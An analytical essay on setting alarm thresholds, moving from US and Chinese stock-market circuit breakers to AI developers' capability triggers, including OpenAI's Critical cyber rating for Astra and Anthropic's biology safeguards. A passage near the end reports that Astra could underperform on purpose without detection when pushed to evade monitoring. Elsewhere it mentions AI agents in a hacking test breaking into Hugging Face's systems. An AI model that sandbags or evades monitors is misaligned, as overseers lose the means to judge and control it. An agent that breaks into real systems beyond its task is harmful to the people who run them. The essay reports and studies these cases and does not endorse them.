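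In a notice to investors after the crash, the SEC said its staff had asked the exchanges to revisit a threshold that was "rarely triggered". The better reason for lowering the threshold was that it had failed to trigger a halt when liquidity ran out. Rare triggering is a poor reason, because a trigger for a rare event should fire rarely. According to the law firm Seyfarth, an advisory committee to the SEC and the futures regulator suggested considering a first halt as short as ten minutes, a cut-off as late as 3:30 p.m. and the S&P 500 as the signal.

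The 2012 rules followed this advice fairly closely. They halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7%, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. Neither halt can begin after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. Exchanges recalculate the thresholds daily. The 1998 rules converted the percentages into points only once a quarter, so the thresholds could drift somewhat from the intended percentages.

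The Working Group explains that the industry decided, in effect, to "split the difference". The new figures are close to the midpoints between the old ones. For the first threshold, the midpoint is 7.25%, halfway between 4.5%, which had been too low, and 10%, which had been too high. For the second, it is 13.5%, halfway between 7% and 20%. Two errors in opposite directions suggest that the right threshold lies between them, but the evidence on each old figure came from only one day's trading.

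The shorter halt strengthens the case for the lower threshold because, under the cost rule from earlier, the threshold should fall when the cost of a false alarm falls. For example, if a shorter halt cut that cost to a quarter of its previous level, a probability threshold of 10% would fall to about 3%. The exchanges did not publish such a calculation, but shortening the halt and lowering the threshold together was consistent with the rule.

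It is unclear whether the new rules would have helped in 2010. At about 2:45 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and the market began to recover around then. A 15-minute halt might have spared people from selling at absurdly low prices, or delayed a recovery that was about to begin.

### The four halts of March 2020

The 2012 thresholds went untested until COVID-19 reached Europe and the United States. The S&P 500 then fell by more than 6% on five of eight trading days, and four of those falls set off a halt.

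| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Fall at close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 11 | None | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The mechanics worked well. All 9,000-plus securities on the stock exchanges stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 stock resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weakest part was the futures market, where CME staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute late.

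The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges also found that share returns stabilised on average, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022). Both groups represent or include the exchanges that run the circuit breakers.

In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the thresholds permanent, the SEC agreed that the halts had done no apparent harm but called the evidence that they had calmed the market inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with what followed. Prices are normally most volatile at the start of the day and then settle, with or without a halt. Some shares also became more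 volatile after trading resumed.

Neither review directly examined whether the halts were false alarms. The halt on 18 March is the easiest to judge because it came in the middle of the day, after a gradual fall. For most groups of securities, about as many shares were available at the best quoted prices in the minutes before the halt as in January, before the turmoil. By the test that SEC staff had applied to the 1997 halts, this looks like a false alarm.

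That conclusion is tentative, since orders at the best price are only one part of liquidity and quotes were changing unusually fast that day. The three morning halts are even harder to classify. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, before the opening auctions for most of its stocks had finished, and the halt in practice delayed the start of trading.

Some members of an industry task force initially doubted that halts so soon after the opening made sense. They considered starting the circuit breaker at 9:45 a.m. or using a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes. The task force left the rule alone because traders were used to it and important news might break just before the opening. It had decided not to recommend any change unless something had demonstrably gone wrong. This is a higher standard than the exchanges had applied in 1998 or 2012. It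 avoids another reversal, but it also keeps thresholds that nobody ever had good evidence for.

In October 2020, CME did change one threshold, widening the limit on overnight falls in its S&P 500 futures from 5% to 7%. The futures had hit the 5% limit before each of the three morning halts, so traders could not tell from them whether shares were likely to open down 7%. CME also began reopening futures five minutes before the end of a market-wide halt, to give traders an idea of where share prices should start.

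The 2022 order also requires exchanges to review the circuit breaker after any halt and send the SEC a report within six months. They must also review the rules whenever the market falls more than 5%, even without a halt, but need to report on that review only if they recommend a change. Reviewing these smaller falls should provide more evidence, because days that nearly trigger a halt can also show whether liquidity was running out.

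### What a count of past falls can justify

To support keeping the 7% threshold, the Working Group counted how often the S&P 500 had fallen that far below its previous close at any point in the day. This had happened 16 times since 1962, including the four days in March 2020. This count is a simple back-test, which applies a rule to past data to see when the rule would have fired.

Sixteen falls in about 59 years is one every 3.7 years, or one in roughly 930 trading days. Even if all 16 had each set off a single, needless 15-minute halt, investors would have lost four hours of trading in 59 years. Deeper falls could have stopped trading for longer, and falls late in the afternoon would not have stopped it at all. The count is therefore good evidence that a 7% threshold does not interrupt trading too often.

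The count is much weaker evidence that 7% is the right threshold. It doesn't show on how many of the 16 days liquidity was running out, so the false-alarm ratio can't be calculated from it. It also leaves out days when liquidity ran out after a smaller fall. To find those misses, researchers would have to examine liquidity on days when the index fell by, say, 4% to 7%.

SEC staff had used a similar count in 1998 to argue the opposite. They reasoned that a fall of 4.54% was too small to justify a halt, partly because it had happened on 11 days since 1945, or once every 4.7 years. By these figures, the threshold they considered too low would have fired slightly less often than the one now considered right. The two counts are not fully comparable, because the 1998 count used one-day falls in the Dow, while the other used the S&P 500's lowest point during the day and included the crises of 2008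 and 2020. Still, the comparison shows that rarity alone could not have settled either decision. The stronger arguments were that traders in 1997 had no trouble selling and that a halt now does less harm.

An average also hides how the falls cluster. Four of the 16 came within eight trading days. A threshold that averages one halt every few years may produce none for a decade and then several in a fortnight, when investors are already frightened. Setting the threshold as a percentage prevents the drift that a rising index causes, but it doesn't adjust for market turbulence.

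The same method can compare thresholds. At the prices of March 2020, a 6% threshold would have produced five halts, a 9% threshold three and a 10% threshold one. But a back-test assumes that people would have traded the same way under a different rule. The March 2020 prices came from days when trading did stop at 7%, and nobody knows how far the market would have fallen without those halts. Most of the older falls have the reverse problem, because they happened when no circuit breaker was close enough to influence traders.

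### The magnet effect

That assumption fails if the threshold attracts selling. An investor who expects trading to stop soon may sell at once to avoid being trapped, and if enough investors do so, they cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. It would make a circuit breaker produce some of its own false alarms, and a more sensitive one would do so more often.

The two halts of October 1997 provide contrasting evidence on the magnet effect, in which a threshold pulls prices towards it. Before the first halt, the Dow came within seven points of the threshold at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, which is hard to explain if the threshold was pulling prices down. Trading also did not surge just before that halt. Almost every firm that SEC staff interviewed, however, reported a strong magnet effect before the second halt.

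| Period on 27 October 1997 | Average fall in S&P 500 shares per minute |
| --- | --- |
| 9:30 a.m. to 1:03 p.m. | 0.01% |
| 1:03 to 2:35 p.m. | 0.03% |
| 3:06 to 3:30 p.m., before the second halt | 0.10% |

Prices fell fastest after the first halt, but the decline did not steadily accelerate as they neared the second threshold. SEC staff concluded that there may have been some magnet effect, but that one event could not prove it. Traders had more reason to hurry the second time because they knew the next halt would end the session.

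In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon and reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening and reached 7% within a minute or two of the halt ending. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days, and said it had had some magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so push prices towards the threshold.

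The speed of the second falls suggests that the circuit breaker contributed to them, but investors had other reasons to sell. Economic news was poor, the currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. Large falls also continued without the circuit breaker, including one of about 5% on 11 January. In 2015 the index had closed down by 5% or more on about ten days, and on roughly half of those days the fall exceeded 7%. If that pattern had continued, there would have been about a one in four chance of both January falls reaching 7% even without the circuit breaker.

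Statistical studies have not settled whether the Chinese halts had a magnet effect, and some found none. There was a case for dropping the rule even without one, because a simple back-test would have shown that a 5% threshold was likely to be triggered many times a year in such a volatile market.

Theory shows that a magnet effect doesn't require panic. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues model a market in which optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. Normally the optimists can sell gradually as prices fall. But they can't sell during a halt, so when one is close they have to reduce their borrowing by selling shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price. The circuit breaker therefore lowers prices and makes them more volatile, and the closer the price gets to the threshold, the more the rule raises the chance of reaching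 it.

In the basic version of the model, a halt lasts for the rest of the day, so the result applies more directly to the closures in China and in 1997 than to a 15-minute pause. The model also leaves out the disorderly trading that halts are meant to prevent, so it identifies a drawback of circuit breakers but cannot show whether the drawback outweighs the benefit.

In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited China as a reason to raise the first US threshold from 7% back to 10%. The Working Group rejected the idea after March 2020. It noted that the index had fallen 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. Prices also fell further after trading resumed on all four days with a halt, which suggested to the group that prices were not tied to the thresholds. The one member who had also served on the subcommittee agreed.

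These observations show that a threshold does not always pull the market down to it, but they are a weak test for a smaller effect. Further falls after a halt provide little evidence about whether traders rushed to sell before it, and the three morning halts came too early for a rush to develop. A better test would compare how fast prices fell between 6% and 7% with how fast they fell in similar sell-offs when no threshold was near. The gradual fall on 18 March is evidence against a strong effect. The Working Group had no data on the 20% threshold, which would close the market, and drew no conclusion about it.

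The signs of a magnet effect are strongest in cases where the next threshold was close and crossing it would end trading for the day. The gap between the first and second thresholds was 2.6 percentage points on 27 October 1997 and 2 points in China. Under current US rules it is 6 points, and the second halt is as short as the first. Even if the 7% threshold attracts some selling, the wider gap and short second halt limit its effect.

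### Choosing what to measure

A recalibration can change the signal as well as the threshold. The 2012 switch from the Dow to the S&P 500 replaced an index of 30 companies with one of 500. In 2021 the Working Group considered using the price of a single widely traded product instead, such as a futures contract or a fund that tracks the index. It decided against this because a burst of orders can briefly distort the price of a single product. In December 2020 the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 jumped from about $365 to $378 and fell back in less than a second, a rise of almost 4% with no news to explain it.

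An index averages out such errors, but it must be calculated correctly. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates it at three data centres and compares the results. The Working Group still considered the calculation a single point of failure because there was no fully independent backup, and the company said it would arrange one. The missile warning failures of 1979 and 1980 showed that false data can enter a system downstream of its sensors.

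### Pauses in single shares

The flash crash had been much worse in some shares than in others, so regulators also introduced trading pauses for individual securities. Under the current rules, a share in a large company normally has to trade within 5% of its average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $25, the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. When the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best offer to buy rises to the top, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel those orders. If they don't, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

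The response is staged, and the first stage resolves most alarms. In 2025, prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times, and only 11% of those cases led to a pause, according to the *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the LULD Operating Committee, the group of exchanges that runs the system.

The system's worst day was 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent the S&P 500 down about 5% at the opening. The fall was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but trading paused 1,278 times in 471 securities. Many of the securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. When some of the shares in a basket are not trading, traders struggle to tell what the fund is worth. They then withdraw, and the fund's price falls far enough to pause trading in it as well.

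Repeated pauses suggest that trading was resuming at the wrong price. The exchanges left the normal 5% band alone and changed the procedures around it:

- If a share opens without a trade, its first band now starts from the previous day's close, because the midpoint of the opening quotes can be far from a fair price.
- After a pause, other exchanges wait until the share's main exchange has reopened it.
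- Main exchanges limit how far the price can move in a reopening auction. If the orders would push it further, they extend the auction and widen the limit.

In an opinion piece for Markets Media, the writer expected the second of these changes to reduce repeat pauses. March 2020 provided a rough test of the third. Two exchanges had adopted extended auctions for reopening after a market-wide halt, and Nasdaq had not. The Working Group found that funds on the two exchanges were less likely than those on Nasdaq to pause again within 5 or 30 minutes of reopening. The funds may have differed in other ways, but the result persuaded Nasdaq to adopt the same method.

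### Halts and rule changes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump's tariffs caused the steepest fall in US shares since the pandemic. The S&P 500 lost as much as 3.6% in early trading on 3 April, less than the 7% fall that triggers a halt, as The Express Tribune's *Trump tariffs rattle markets, S&P 500 eyes 7% circuit breaker threshold* (2025) reported. The next day it closed down about 6%, which did not halt trading either but was large enough to require a review under the 2022 order.

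Indonesia changed its thresholds during the same sell-off. Its exchange had stopped trading for 30 minutes on 18 March 2025 after a fall of 5%. Markets elsewhere then fell sharply while the Indonesian exchange was closed for a long holiday. On the morning it reopened, 8 April, the exchange raised its three thresholds from 5%, 10% and 15% to 8%, 15% and 20%. The index opened about 9% lower, so trading still stopped immediately.

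A first threshold of 5% was probably too sensitive for Indonesia, but the exchange raised it to 8% at a bad time. Investors who had planned around 5% learned of the new figure just as they needed it, which defeats much of the purpose of fixing a rule in advance. The 8% threshold triggered trading halts again on two consecutive days in January 2026, after the index provider MSCI raised concerns about how many Indonesian shares were really available to trade.

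Pauses in individual US securities rose 22%, from 8,787 in 2024 to 10,763 in 2025. That is about one per security per year, though roughly two-thirds were in the shares of smaller companies. The Operating Committee concluded that the price bands did not need recalibrating. Its report compares the number of pauses with the previous year's and relates them to each security's volatility. It does not estimate how many pauses were false alarms, so it provides little basis for judging whether a 5% band is too narrow or too wide.

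The committee's main concern was overnight trading, which US stock exchanges planned to begin in December 2026. The existing bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The committee was preparing a proposal for bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., based partly on data from private trading systems already open overnight. Far fewer people trade at night, so a modest order can move a price sharply. Using the daytime 5% band overnight would probably produce more false alarms, while a much wider band would give less protection to anyone selling when there are few buyers.

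## Setting thresholds without a record of past events: AI capability triggers

US stock exchanges could check their 7% threshold by counting how often the market had fallen that far since 1962. The companies that build the most advanced AI models have no comparable record, because their triggers guard against disasters that have never happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that the attackers could not have made without an AI model.

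The developer names a dangerous ability and the safeguards that must be in place if a model has it. Staff test new models for that ability. Typical safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to run a copy of the model.

The best-documented cases come from two US developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to less and separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others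 carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks that exploit them.
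- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

Words such as "many" leave room for judgment, so this is a loose trigger, like a tornado warning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI still used these definitions in September.

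### Why the error rates are unknown

No AI-enabled catastrophe has happened, so a detection rate can't be calculated, and the absence of catastrophes is only weak evidence that the thresholds are right. Suppose ten models have been released without extra safeguards because they fell below a threshold, and none has led to a catastrophe. The chance that such a model leads to one could still be as high as 26%, because even at that rate, ten releases in a row would avoid catastrophe 5% of the time. As with bank supervision, it can also be hard to tell whether an alarm was right after a successful response, because no catastrophe follows either way.

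A partial solution is to score each alarm on whether the model had the ability. This works fairly well for hacking, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network, or look for flaws in real software, and see whether it succeeds. For biological weapons, nobody can responsibly run the full test, so testers rely on exams, planning exercises and harmless laboratory work. Testers can therefore find out within weeks whether a hacking alarm was right, while a biological one may stay unresolved for years.

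### How developers choose the sensitivity

A developer can make a trigger more sensitive by adding a warning level below the dangerous one. Google DeepMind calls its warning levels "alert thresholds". In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the dangerous level, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds to its policy that are earlier or easier to measure and that would trigger less demanding safeguards.

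Developers can also leave a margin for progress between tests. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a test whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and set the warning point a factor of six below the danger level. When tests follow the calendar instead, the margin depends on the speed of progress. If ability doubles every D months and tests are m months apart, then between tests it grows by a factor of

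growth = 2^(m/D)

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

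| Months between tests | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

At the February rate, a six-month margin based on the November estimate would have lasted three and a half months. Newer models then surpassed the February projection as well. A margin based on past progress is too small whenever progress speeds up, so it needs an extra allowance for faster progress.

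A third approach is to add safeguards whenever tests cannot rule a capability out, which puts the burden on the developer to show that the model lacks it. But "cannot rule out" could describe a 2% or a 50% chance that the model has the capability. By the cost rule, a developer should act at 2% only if a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a needless response.

The rule also becomes more sensitive without anyone deciding it should, as the old thresholds in Dow points did. Once every new model passes the quick tests, those tests can't rule anything out, and the trigger fires every time. MENA TECH quotes OpenAI as saying in December 2025 that it was evaluating "as if every new model could reach" High for cybersecurity. This is a sensible default if most new models do reach that level, but developers then need a harder test to identify the ones that don't.

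### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic has a trigger for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, since all the other dangers might then arrive very quickly. The threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, at least partly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. In Anthropic's example, if capability inputs normally grow 9-fold in a year, a doubled rate would be 81-fold.

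The threshold counts as met if Anthropic observes this doubling or expects it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that expectations matter because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind them is already over. Anthropic admitted in a filing for its share offering that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

In August 2026 Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit evaluator that had seen the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought progress could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model did not seem to meet the threshold. The next day it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

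A measurement of 1.97 is too close to 2 to decide the matter, and waiting for a clearer result could have made the response late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, saying the details could help other developers speed up. If it gave the forecasts to an independent reviewer in advance, the reviewer could at least score them later.

### The biology activations of 2025

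In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not determined that it was. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would be acceptable up to a factor of 2.8 and significantly higher at 5 or above. The result was therefore within the acceptable range, but uncomfortably close to its limit.

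OpenAI did much the same two months later. It had warned in June that its models were approaching the High level for biology, and in July it gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the rating a precaution.

The best later evidence is a randomised trial of 153 novices that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When they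 combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This suggests that the written exercises overestimated how much models could help in a real laboratory. But the range is wide, and the trial tested novices, not people with some training, so both activations should still be recorded as "unknown" rather than as false alarms. Anthropic has kept the safeguards and promises in its current policy to maintain or improve them.

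### The Critical rating for Astra

Cybersecurity offers a clearer case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

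On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Since the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI gives both of these break-ins as reasons for the rating.

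Outside tests were less conclusive. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the challenges graded "Hard", compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any graded "Elite". That leaves some doubt about whether Astra met the condition on finding flaws of all severities in many systems. It could still qualify by carrying out a complete attack on a well-defended target.

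The AI Security Institute tested something close to that second condition. Its simulated company network, Zero Energy, took five months to build and, unlike the institute's earlier networks, had no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the results, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

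| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Luck is not a plausible explanation, since a model with a true success rate below 78% would win all 12 times less than 5% of the time. The main doubt is how closely the test resembled a real attack.

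An error in setting up the network gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start and notes that no security team was watching for intruders. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from inside, but weaker evidence that they could do it from the intended starting point. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that the head start was not enough on its own. Repeating the runs with the error fixed would show how much the extra access helped.

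The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This was the right way to check the rating of what a model can do, but the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released version.

On balance, the August alarm looks correct. OpenAI acted on a few days of evidence, and 25 days later it had much stronger evidence for the same conclusion. That evidence confirms that the model had the ability, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have used it to cause a disaster if the safeguards had not been in place.

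### How tests produce false alarms and misses

Tests tend to cause false alarms when they are easier than the real task. The institute's test networks have generally lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts. An intruder who set off as many alerts on a defended network might be removed within the first hour. Written biology tests don't measure the manual skill that the novices in the laboratory trial lacked. A test whose answers have leaked into the training data measures memory as well as ability.

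Misses can occur because testers get less out of a model than a determined user would. They may use poor tools, give the model too little time or make too few attempts. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier, easier network from the institute, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing no successes. Five attempts would have reduced that chance to 17%, and ten to 3%.

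How long a model can work on a problem also matters, so the institute reports progress against the amount of text the model has processed, up to 100 million tokens (pieces of words). A cheaper test that stops at 10 million tokens can't detect an ability that appears only after that point.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do worse on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra could underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitoring. OpenAI had no sign that Astra was doing this unprompted in its capability tests, but this provides limited reassurance because the monitoring could miss it. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list hidden capabilities and undetected awareness of tests among the limitations of its assessment.

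Some of these errors are easier for testers to correct than others. Testers can examine how a model passed and discount the result if it came from a leaked answer or a setup error, but a failure may leave them nothing to examine. A pass therefore deserves more weight than a failure, which is an argument for acting before the evidence is conclusive.

### What needless safeguards cost

The most direct harm from an oversensitive trigger is that filters refuse harmless requests. When Anthropic tested the type of filter it later used for ASL-3, the success rate of attempts to trick the model fell from 86% to 4.4%. The filter refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed about 24% more computing power. By January 2026, a newer version refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and added roughly 1% to computing costs.

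Out of a million ordinary requests, the older filter would wrongly refuse about 3,800 and the newer one about 500. If ten more requests were serious attempts to get help with a weapon, the newer filter would still raise about 50 false alarms for each attempt it caught. That seems acceptable, since most people refused needlessly lose a few minutes, and a single successful attack could kill many people.

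Needless refusals do more harm in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. To repair a flaw, a defender often has to find it and prove that an attack would work, so a filter that blocks the proof may leave the flaw unrepaired. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It planned to give a small group of testers the advanced abilities first, then expand access for defenders.

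False alarms can also interrupt work that has nothing to do with hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might stop long-running tasks by mistake. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but in software built on the model the task stops. The monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin. OpenAI does not say in its announcement how often it expected false flags, and without that figure nobody outside the company can judge whether the setting is too sensitive.

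The delay caused by the Critical trigger is harder to estimate. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Attributing all of that to the trigger would overstate its effect, because some of the delay followed a separate incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Whether AI warnings cry wolf

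In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. Many researchers called this hype. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The warning was a false alarm if read as a prediction that the full model would do serious harm. Later models did make convincing fake text cheap to produce, but that does not vindicate the warning, just as a tornado next spring would not verify a tornado warning issued today. In OpenAI's defence, it had said only that misuse was possible, and its response was reversible and sacrificed little. It delayed one model by nine months and learned something about how people used the smaller versions.

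Critics can also point to more recent cases. No one has shown that either biology activation of 2025 was correct, and AI helped less in the laboratory trial than the written tests had suggested. Developers also have a commercial interest in these announcements, because calling a model dangerously capable advertises its abilities. The same company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and announces the result.

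A trigger's label can also seem out of proportion to the visible response. MENA TECH had described Critical as the level at which a model would not be safe to release. OpenAI confirmed that rating for Astra on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. The release was consistent with OpenAI's framework, since the company judged the new safeguards sufficient, but anyone who knew only the label could reasonably conclude that "Critical" didn't mean much. WHO had a similar problem in 2009, when people took the word "pandemic" to mean mass death.

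The record in cybersecurity is the strongest reply to the critics, because recent errors there have mostly been underestimates rather than false alarms. The AI Security Institute twice underestimated the speed of progress. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the results surprised the institute. The Hugging Face break-in was not a catastrophe, but it showed that a hacking ability could do real harm before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, its highest alarm level.

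The charge therefore has some force for biology, where the alarms remain unconfirmed, but little for cybersecurity. Treating all "AI warnings" as one series hides this difference. A false alarm about fake news in 2019 is almost no evidence of whether a model can break into a network in 2026.

There is little direct evidence on whether earlier warnings have made people respond less to later ones. Developers can switch on their own filters whether or not the public believes them. But Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their defences now. That advice works only if people act on it. The earlier experiments on warnings suggest that attaching a probability would help, and "cannot rule out" does not give one.
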